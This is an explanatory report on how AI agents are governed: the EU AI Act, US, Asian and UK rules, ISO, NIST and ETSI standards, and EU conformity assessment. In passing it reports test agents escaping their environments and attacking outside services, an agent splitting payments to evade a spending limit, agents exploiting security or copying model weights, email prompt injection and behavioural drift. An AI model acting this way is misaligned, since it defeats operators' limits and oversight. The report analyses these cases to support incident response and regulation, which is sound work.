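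The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It says a developer's own model need not count as on the market if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Breaking into another organisation's computers hardly seems purely internal. But the preamble deals with how a company chooses to use its model, and neither company says it chose to use its model for a break-in.

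The Commission also cites the timing of the duties on advanced models, which it told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The rules for kettles, by contrast, take effect when a unit goes on sale. The longer coverage suits a model that the company later releases, but the Commission's argument is less convincing for one that never leaves the laboratory, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this product-law vocabulary makes incidents before release hard to classify.

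### Whether the rules are enough

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging cases one by one does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped agents. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape into the real world.

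The AI Office's powers are also disputed. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office cannot restrict a model and that fines are its strongest power. This appears to be mistaken, since the Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell makes a better practical objection, that a model may stay available online whatever the Commission orders. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised with Soares the related problem that a company can say it has shut down the model in question and is now using another one.

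The Commission's legal powers look broader than its critics sometimes suggest, but using them depends heavily on what companies disclose. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Uuk describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups ask the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but not enough resources, expertise or political backing.

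This debate is almost entirely about the largest developers. For an ordinary high-risk agent, much will depend on the harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, most of which are still unfinished. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy group, which predicts that these standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. The people writing the standards have recognised that agents raise separate problems, but Nannini and colleagues find that the January 2026 drafts address these only in part.

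## What do governments outside the EU require of agents?

Most of what governments outside the EU have written specifically about agents is voluntary. Their binding rules mostly cover things an agent may involve, such as a very large AI model, personal data, or decisions about jobs and loans. Few safety rules therefore apply specifically to an online shop's refund agent in the United States, Singapore, China, South Korea or the United Kingdom, although the shop must still obey ordinary consumer law.

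### The United States has no federal minimum

No US federal law sets a minimum safety standard for all deployed agents. Under older laws, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose agent deceives customers, and separate rules cover AI in medical devices and vehicles. But the federal government does not check an ordinary office agent before it goes on sale, and no general federal rule specifies what its logs must contain or when its provider must retest it.

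The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), the order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a voluntary framework for working with AI developers.

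American documents on agents have also become harder to find because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a federal document an "SI agent" may now be an ordinary AI agent. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

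The change also affected the main federal office for agent standards. The office, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate AI companies.

### NIST's work on agents

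In February 2026 the centre launched a programme on agents, which it described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three parts:

- helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents work with other software;
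- funding and carrying out research on agents' security and identity.

The announcement is as much about adoption as about safety. NIST is concerned that companies will hold back from using agents if they cannot rely on them or connect them to other systems. It wants industry to lead the work and began by asking companies for comments.

According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST's work on agents is not binding regulation, but NIST's frameworks often influence what customers demand in contracts and what supervisors expect of banks. Many organisations base their AI policies on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. A bank might therefore have to follow NIST's advice on agents in practice, while a small online shop could ignore it.

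In one consultation, NIST asked how developers should secure agents. According to Pillsbury, the topics included human supervision, logs, testing and change management. Change management is the closest that NIST's early work on agents came to the problem of a system that differs from the one its provider tested.

### Identifying an agent

NIST has done more on identity. If the refund agent uses an employee's login, the shop's records will show that the employee paid every refund, and the shop cannot cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Giving the agent its own identity lets the shop limit what the agent may do, trace its actions and withdraw its access.

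NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks how a company should identify its agents, check that an agent is the one it claims to be, and revoke its digital keys. It also asks what information an agent's identity record needs to include. This matters for agents that change, because if the provider replaces the model but the agent keeps its old login, the company's other systems will treat it as the same agent. A record that included the versions of the model and instructions could reveal the change.

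In August NIST published a blog post on the responses it had received. Many of the security problems it described had existed in identity systems for decades. NIST advised building on existing identity standards, which suggests that companies could fix many of these problems without waiting for a standard written for agents.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

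Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government did not yet have a single system for establishing its own agents' identities across agencies either, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Security controls for agents

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, such as limiting who can open a file and recording who opened it. Since few organisations need every control, NIST writes "overlays" for particular situations. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with extra guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline.

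NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents working together. Neither was available when NIST last updated the project page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026. The page listed both as proposed uses and offered a downloadable outline only for the overlay on predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts demand.

The finished overlays will probably help most with attacks and leaks, because the project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A refund agent could meet all three aims and still give refunds too freely, so the overlays would need to be combined with tests of how well the agent does its job.

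### The ten practices on agent incidents

The most detailed federal guidance on agents came out in October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

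| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test the monitoring tools and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit unwanted activity and stop it |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Publish information about the incident |

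The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the three agencies say it may also apply to deployers of such agents. Much of the advice on preparation would suit an ordinary business, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list and building a way to stop it quickly. Because of what the most capable agents can do, the agencies also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in developers' security frequently, and to look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights.

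The practices deal with what the agencies call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's limits. The agencies give unauthorised payments as one example, so the definition could cover a refund agent that split a €200 refund into four payments to avoid its €50 limit.

The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out other ways the same agent could lose money. If a customer hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. Paying €30 to the wrong customer probably doesn't count either, because the agent stayed within its limit. Behavioural drift is harder to classify. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, an agent came to favour refunds after one high rating, and it may be hard to tell which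 of such an agent's refunds first breaks an unwritten policy. The agencies also ask developers to set criteria for near-misses, which might catch drift earlier.

Practice 7 comes closest to a rule on changes to agents. Under it, an organisation should check its containment measures before restarting an agent after an incident. This check would not apply to a routine model update that doesn't follow an incident.

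It is also unclear who should do what when a developer, a provider and a deployer are all involved. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary of the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

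### State laws

Some American states have passed binding laws, but the best known cover developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and review it every year.

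SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model when this results in injury or death. The law does not apply to a start-up that builds a refund agent on a rented model. Adding a tool or turning on memory would not normally require a new report.

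New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that was closer to the EU's, but it never took effect. It covered AI systems that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A deployer would have had to assess the system's effects every year, and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Changes that came from the system's own learning would not have counted if the deployer had predicted and documented them in its first assessment. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that applies from January 2027. The new law focuses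 on telling people about automated decisions and giving them ways to challenge the results.

Another California law, AB 316, applies to many more agents. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. AB 316 does not require tests or logs, but it gives companies a reason to run tests and keep logs, since they may have to explain what their agents did.

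In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself cancel any state law, so companies still have to comply with these laws unless a court or Congress blocks them.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It recommends that they limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

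The refund shop would first decide whether an agent should handle refunds at all, and then which tools and data it needs. The agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department that is accountable for it. The shop should decide which actions need a person's approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones, such as large payments or deleting records. It should also check that approval still works, because people who approve hundreds of correct actions tend to stop looking closely.

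The framework advises deployers to test before launch whether an agent finishes its task, follows its policies and uses its tools correctly. They should then introduce the agent gradually, perhaps to a few trained users at first, and keep monitoring and testing it. This suits adaptive systems better than a single approval does. However, the framework sets no numerical threshold for stopping an agent, and no authority penalises a company merely for ignoring the advice.

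### China

China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers its AI to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images or other content for people in mainland China, but not companies that use such systems only internally. The measures would probably apply to the refund agent if it chatted with customers, but they would not apply to an agent that sorted the shop's invoices.

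A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If the registered details change, the provider must update them within ten working days. This rule applies only after a change has happened, and only to the registered details, which would probably not include an agent's growing memory.

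China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and since November 2025 most operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. These rules are not specific to AI, and a network log may not show why an agent took an action.

In February 2026 the government's industry ministry also warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks if they set it up badly. It urged organisations to check whether their installations were open to the internet and to strengthen identity checks and access controls.

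### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products or services based on it, and has no separate category for agents. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative AI, so the refund agent's customers should be told that it does.

The law adds duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The company must have a plan for managing risks, protect users, explain results as far as is technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures. These duties would probably apply to the provider of a hiring agent but not to the provider of a refund agent.

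Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations may also have to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These requirements allow for changes in risk after release, but few agent providers train such models.

Enforcement is light for now. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

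### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law, so agents come under existing laws that several regulators enforce. Data protection law matters most for an agent that makes decisions about people. If a hiring agent rejects an applicant without meaningful human involvement, the employer must tell the applicant about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

UK data protection law also deals with change indirectly. An organisation must assess the effects of a high-risk use of personal data before starting it, and review the assessment when the risk changes. Connecting a hiring agent to applicants' social media accounts would be a clear reason to review it. The organisation must also report most personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Neither duty applies when an agent deletes a company's software but doesn't affect or use personal data.

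The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026, emphasising that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. In March the Competition and Markets Authority similarly advised businesses using agents with consumers that they are responsible for what their agents do, as they would be for an employee's actions. The authority can fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, so this law may pose a greater risk to the refund shop than any AI rule discussed above.

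### How the rules compare

| Place | Binding force | Human approval | Identity | Logs | Change control | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Voluntary guidance; no general minimum | No general rule | NIST is developing guidance | Advice to keep evidence of incidents | Advice to check containment before restarting an agent after an incident | Voluntary |
| California (SB 53) and New York | Binding on developers of the largest models; New York from 2027 | None | None | None | California requires a report on a new or substantially modified model | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; New York: 72 hours |
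| Singapore | Voluntary | Advised for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Advised, with a link to a responsible person or department | Advised | Gradual launch, then continued testing and monitoring | No fixed deadline |
| China | Binding, mainly for public services | No general rule | Advice on access controls | Network logs for six months | Some services must update their registration within ten working days | Four hours for most operators after a serious cybersecurity incident |
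| South Korea | Binding, with fines suspended at first | Oversight of high-impact AI, but not approval of each action | None | Documents on safety measures for high-impact AI | Risk management throughout the life of the largest models | Developers of the largest models need a response system |
| UK | Binding data and consumer law; voluntary advice on agents | A right to human intervention in some decisions | None | No rule specific to agents | Review of the data protection assessment when risks change | 72 hours for most personal data breaches |

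## What do the international standards on AI risk management ask for?

The best-known international standards on AI risk management set requirements for the organisation that develops or uses an AI system, and very few for the system itself. They are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves a new system and what staff do when it fails. A product standard for kettles, by contrast, might set a maximum leakage current, which a laboratory can measure on a sample.

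Management standards are attractive for agents because a company can keep the same processes while its agent's model, tools and memory change. But a company can follow those processes carefully and still have an unsafe agent.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The main standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system*, published in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. According to its introduction, systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use and need special consideration. The standard shares its structure with ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing management system.

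Suppose the online shop adopts the standard for its refund agent. It would go through a repeating cycle:

- **Planning.** The shop decides which of its activities the management system will cover, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses the agent against them and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs and monitoring. The shop can leave some out if it explains why. It must also assess how the agent could affect individuals and society.
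- **Operation.** The shop puts the controls in place and keeps records. It repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals, and also when significant changes are proposed or occur.
- **Evaluation.** The shop monitors its system, audits itself and has its managers review the results. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that organisations are free to decide what exactly to monitor and measure. The shop might count mistaken refunds, or it might mostly count how many employees have finished their AI training.
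- **Correction.** When the shop finds that it has not met a requirement, it fixes the problem, looks for the cause and later checks whether the fix worked. For example, an employee might have raised the refund limit to €500 without the risk assessment that the shop's own procedure calls for.

A mistaken refund does not necessarily require this kind of correction. The standard defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, and the shop may have decided in advance that a few mistaken refunds are acceptable.

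### What a certificate covers

A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. The resulting certificate covers the company's management system, not any particular agent. The company also sets the boundaries of that system, so a software firm could include the department that builds its hiring tool and leave out the one that builds its refund agent. To find out whether the refund agent's department is included, a customer has to read the certificate's stated scope.

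ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that audit and certify AI companies, not to the companies themselves. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and aims to make them competent, consistent and reliable when they audit AI companies.

Under the general rules, a certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier carries out a smaller surveillance audit at least once each calendar year. Between audits, the company must report major changes to its management system. Replacing an agent's model might not count as a major change if the company followed its usual procedure. The company's certificate could therefore remain valid even if its refund agent is on its third model since the auditor's last visit.

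CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing the text, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. The "EN" now in its name can cause confusion, because it is still not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. EN 18286 is the separate European standard on quality management that the Commission requested.

### Guidance on risks and impacts

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment but gives little detail on how to do either. Two other documents provide that detail, but both are guidance, so companies do not get certified against them.

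ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It describes how an organisation can identify risks, judge how serious they are, decide what to do about them and review the results. It also lists common sources of risk, such as a system's level of automation and the complexity of its surroundings. The shop could use the list to work out what might go wrong if its agent pays refunds without a person's approval, or receives complaints about a product it has never encountered.

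ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers impact assessments. It explains when to carry one out, whom to involve and how to document the effects of a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. It also advises organisations to decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review.

The two assessments can reveal different problems. In a risk assessment, the shop might start with the money it could lose through mistaken refunds. In an impact assessment, it starts with the people affected, and might find that the agent rejects valid claims more often when customers write in a second language.

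### NIST's four functions

The voluntary framework on which many American organisations base their AI policies, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), covers all kinds of AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, each with a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve. For the refund agent, they might lead to the following actions:

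| Function | Purpose | One action for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | List the agent in an inventory of AI systems and name the person who may change its refund limit |
| Map | Understand the system's use and whom it affects | Write down which refunds the agent may pay, which outside model it uses and who loses out if it makes a mistake |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Have an employee check 200 randomly chosen decisions each week, counting wrong payments and wrong refusals separately |
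| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks | Stop automatic payments and send cases to staff if errors exceed the shop's limit |

NIST gives these actions as examples and does not prescribe them. It describes its outcomes as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps, and organisations may choose among them. Several of the outcomes suit agents well, including monitoring a system's components in production, tracking any pre-trained model it uses and having a way to deactivate it if it behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

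NIST is revising the framework, which is nearly four years old, but had not issued a new version by autumn 2026. Organisations can also use "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, published in April 2026. As of mid-2026, the page listed no profile for agents.

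Companies and other organisations have asked NIST for a profile or overlay specific to agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews the responses to NIST's consultation on securing agents and finds that this was among the most repeated requests. Respondents also often asked for monitoring that can return an agent to an earlier state, and for rules that ordinary software enforces predictably. NIST's planned overlays for agents would meet only the information security part of these requests.

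### Standards closer to the system

A few documents deal more directly with how an AI system should work. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, covers controllability, meaning whether a person or another system can take control of an AI system when necessary. This includes whether the controller can observe the AI system's current state, how control passes between them, and how much time and effort the handover takes.

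These details matter when an employee interrupts an agent halfway through a task. Suppose the refund agent has marked an order as refunded but has not yet sent the money. A stop button alone would leave the customer unpaid and the shop's records wrong. The employee also needs to see which steps the agent has completed, and be able to reverse them or finish the rest. The specification gives designers a way to analyse such a handover but sets no single time limit for all systems.

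Functional safety is an older field that covers the parts of a system that prevent injury, such as a sensor that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical targets, unlike most of the documents discussed here. For a safety function in continuous use, the lowest of its four levels requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires less than one per 100 million hours. It also requires engineers to analyse how a modification could affect safety before they make it.

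These targets are hard to apply to a language model. Engineers apply the calculations to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, whose rate they can often estimate. For software, the standard prescribes design and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, examines the use of AI in such systems. It sorts AI technologies into three classes, from those that existing functional safety standards can handle to those for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods. A large language model that controlled a safety function would probably belong in or near the last class.

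The report also describes a more practical arrangement, in which a conventional safety function limits equipment that AI controls. The refund agent cannot injure anyone, but the shop could apply the same idea by having its payment system block any refund above €50 and any second refund on the same order. Respondents asked NIST for predictable rules of this kind. The rule would keep working if the agent's model or memory changed, as long as the agent could not alter the payment system. It would not stop the agent from paying €30 to the wrong customer. ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification on functional safety and AI, numbered 22440.

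ETSI's baseline for AI cybersecurity is more directly useful to companies that run office agents. ETSI drew on a British government code of practice, first published the baseline as a technical specification in 2025, and announced the European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal and divide duties among developers, system operators and those who control the data. Under these principles, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and developers should record changes to system prompts. The baseline covers only security and is separate from the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act.

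### What happens when an agent changes

Under most of these documents, an organisation should act when its AI system changes. ISO/IEC 42001 imposes the strongest general duty. Besides repeating its risk assessment after a significant change, the organisation must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and deal with any harmful effects.

This wording suits agents better than the rules for kettles do, because an unintended change could be behavioural drift or a habit the agent picks up from its memory. But a company can review only the changes it notices, and the shop may not notice when a developer points a model's alias to a new version.

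Regular reviews can catch some unnoticed changes, but the shop chooses how often to hold them. The agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation came to favour refunds. If the shop's agent did the same in the week after an annual review, it could handle complaints for almost a year before the next one. Continuous monitoring would be more likely to catch the problem, provided the shop had chosen to measure unreasonable refunds.

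The word "significant" leaves room for judgement too. A new model would normally seem significant, but a single new line in the system prompt might not, even if it had a larger effect on the agent's decisions. ETSI's baseline is more specific about testing. It tells developers to treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and to repeat their security tests, although developers still have to decide which updates are major. It also tells operators to watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security.

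### Who chooses the limit

None of the management documents sets a maximum error rate for an agent. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to write its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance either, and advises organisations to define a reasonable one where no law, regulation or established guideline does.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, so one shop might stop its agent when 0.1% of refunds go to the wrong person, while another accepts 5%. Both could conform to the standard if they applied their criteria consistently and met their legal obligations, though an auditor could still question whether 5% was sensible.

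This flexibility makes sense because the same documents apply to film recommendations and to estimates of surgical risk, and no single error rate would suit both. NIST says that acceptable risk depends highly on context and use, and concedes that a risk management framework may not be easy to apply where people cannot yet settle how much risk to tolerate. But the flexibility also makes conformity hard to interpret, because a buyer who learns that two agents come from conforming companies cannot tell which agent makes fewer mistakes.

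| Document | Status in 2026 | Action when a system changes | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023; European standard since March 2026 | Reassess after significant changes; review unintended ones | The organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance, published 2023 | Advice to keep monitoring and reviewing risks | The organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance, published 2025 | Advice to review the impact assessment | The organisation chooses |
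| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published 2025 | Concerns certifiers, not AI systems | None for AI systems |
| NIST AI RMF | Published 2023; under revision | Monitoring and change management, both voluntary | The organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Focuses on transferring control | No general limit |
| IEC 61508 | Established functional safety standard | Analyse a modification's effect on safety first | Yes, for hardware failures |
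| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, published 2024 | Discusses methods but sets no requirements | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, announced January 2026 | Repeat security tests after a major update | No general limit on errors |

### Risk to the organisation and risk to other people

Critics can object that these standards help an organisation protect itself more than they protect everyone else. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which in management standards usually means an effect on the organisation's objectives. The organisation must identify the people its AI affects and their needs, but it decides which of those needs its management system will address.

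Some risk management is explicitly about risks to the organisation itself. In October 2026 NIST published a draft guide to managing technology risks, including those from AI, alongside an organisation's other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that this approach lets organisations express risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms". This helps executives divide a budget between, for example, AI safety and fire safety, but it can also hide harm that costs the organisation nothing. If the refund agent rejects valid claims, the shop saves money on every customer who gives up. A purely financial risk register would show a problem only if enough customers complained, sued or went elsewhere.

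The objection is weaker against the AI standards themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and societies, and to consider the results when it assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing these effects. NIST's framework covers harm to people, communities and the environment, and recommends giving users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. A shop that followed this advice would be much more likely to discover that its agent was rejecting valid claims.

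However, the standard does not require the shop to reduce the harm it discovers to any particular level, and the customers who lose money have no say in how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Consumer law still entitles them to their money, but each customer has to notice the mistake and pursue the claim. The shop could record that its agent wrongly refuses one valid claim in fifty, offer an appeal that few people use, and still have a management system that conforms to the standard.

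## How is a high-risk agent assessed before it is sold in the EU?

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider has to show that the particular system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each organisation decide how many mistakes its AI may make. But the provider of a hiring agent can do the assessment itself, without an outside body examining the agent.

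The procedure becomes compulsory for agents used in hiring in December 2027. It is similar to the one for a kettle, but the provider also needs a quality management system and has to register the agent in an EU database.

### Fixing the intended purpose

Suppose a software company has built an agent to read CVs, rank applicants, interview some of them by chat and draft rejections. The company first writes down the agent's intended purpose, because all the later tests and documents refer to it. Under the Act, the purpose includes the context and conditions of use. A useful description would state which kinds of job and which languages the agent is meant for, and which actions it may take without a person's approval.

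A broad description of the agent's purpose helps sales but makes the assessment much larger. A company can put together a manageable set of tests for an agent that "ranks applicants for warehouse jobs from CVs in German". If the description is "supports recruitment", the company also needs evidence that the agent works for surgeons, lorry drivers and apprentices. The actions an agent can take add to the work too. If it sends rejections instead of only drafting them, the company also has to test what happens when the email system fails halfway through a list.

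### Setting up a quality management system

Article 17 requires the provider to keep written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and the handling of modifications. The provider must also state the responsibilities of its managers and staff. A small company can have simpler procedures than a large one, as long as it still gives the level of protection the Act requires.

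This is the only step with a finished European standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. Because EN 18286 is now listed, a provider that follows it can rely on a presumption of conformity.

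Under EN 18286, an authority would assume that the company's quality management is in order, but not that the hiring agent ranks applicants accurately or resists attacks. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", but its effect for the hiring agent is narrower.

The exact scope of the presumption of conformity is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, interprets the presumption as covering the requirements that the standard's Annex ZA matches to its clauses. The Commission's decision to list the standard supports that interpretation.

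Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), equates quality with compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, so a company cannot simply choose its own goals. The draft has separate clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The clause on suppliers matters to most agent companies because they rent their models. An optional annex covers consulting affected people about their fundamental rights, which for a hiring agent could mean talking to job applicants and trade unions. A provider that already has a quality system, such as a maker of medical devices, can add the new requirements to it.

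### Compiling the technical file

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical file. For the hiring agent, the main items would be:

- the agent's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- the systems it works with, such as the applicant database, calendar and email;
- the rented language model and other outside components, and how the company integrated or changed them;
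- the training and test data, and where they came from;
- the measures that let people oversee the agent;
- the test methods and results, with dated and signed reports;
- the risk analysis, the security measures and any changes the company has planned in advance;
- the standards the company applied, and its plan for post-market monitoring.

Annex IV does not mention an agent's permissions by name, but a careful provider would list them anyway.

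The test reports also need more thought than a kettle's would. An agent's results vary between attempts, so the company could run it five times on 400 past applications and report how often the shortlist changed. It could then change only the names on the CVs and repeat the test to check for bias. Each report should identify the model, instructions and tools tested, so that readers can later tell which agent the results describe.

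The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger "small mid-caps", provide some of this documentation in a simpler form, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of every size must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

### Choosing the route

The company now carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 offers different routes, depending mainly on what the system is for.

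A company that makes an agent used for hiring assesses it under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The company checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical file shows that the agent meets the requirements, and that its actual design process and monitoring plan match the file. It does not have to send the file to anyone. The same procedure applies to six other areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

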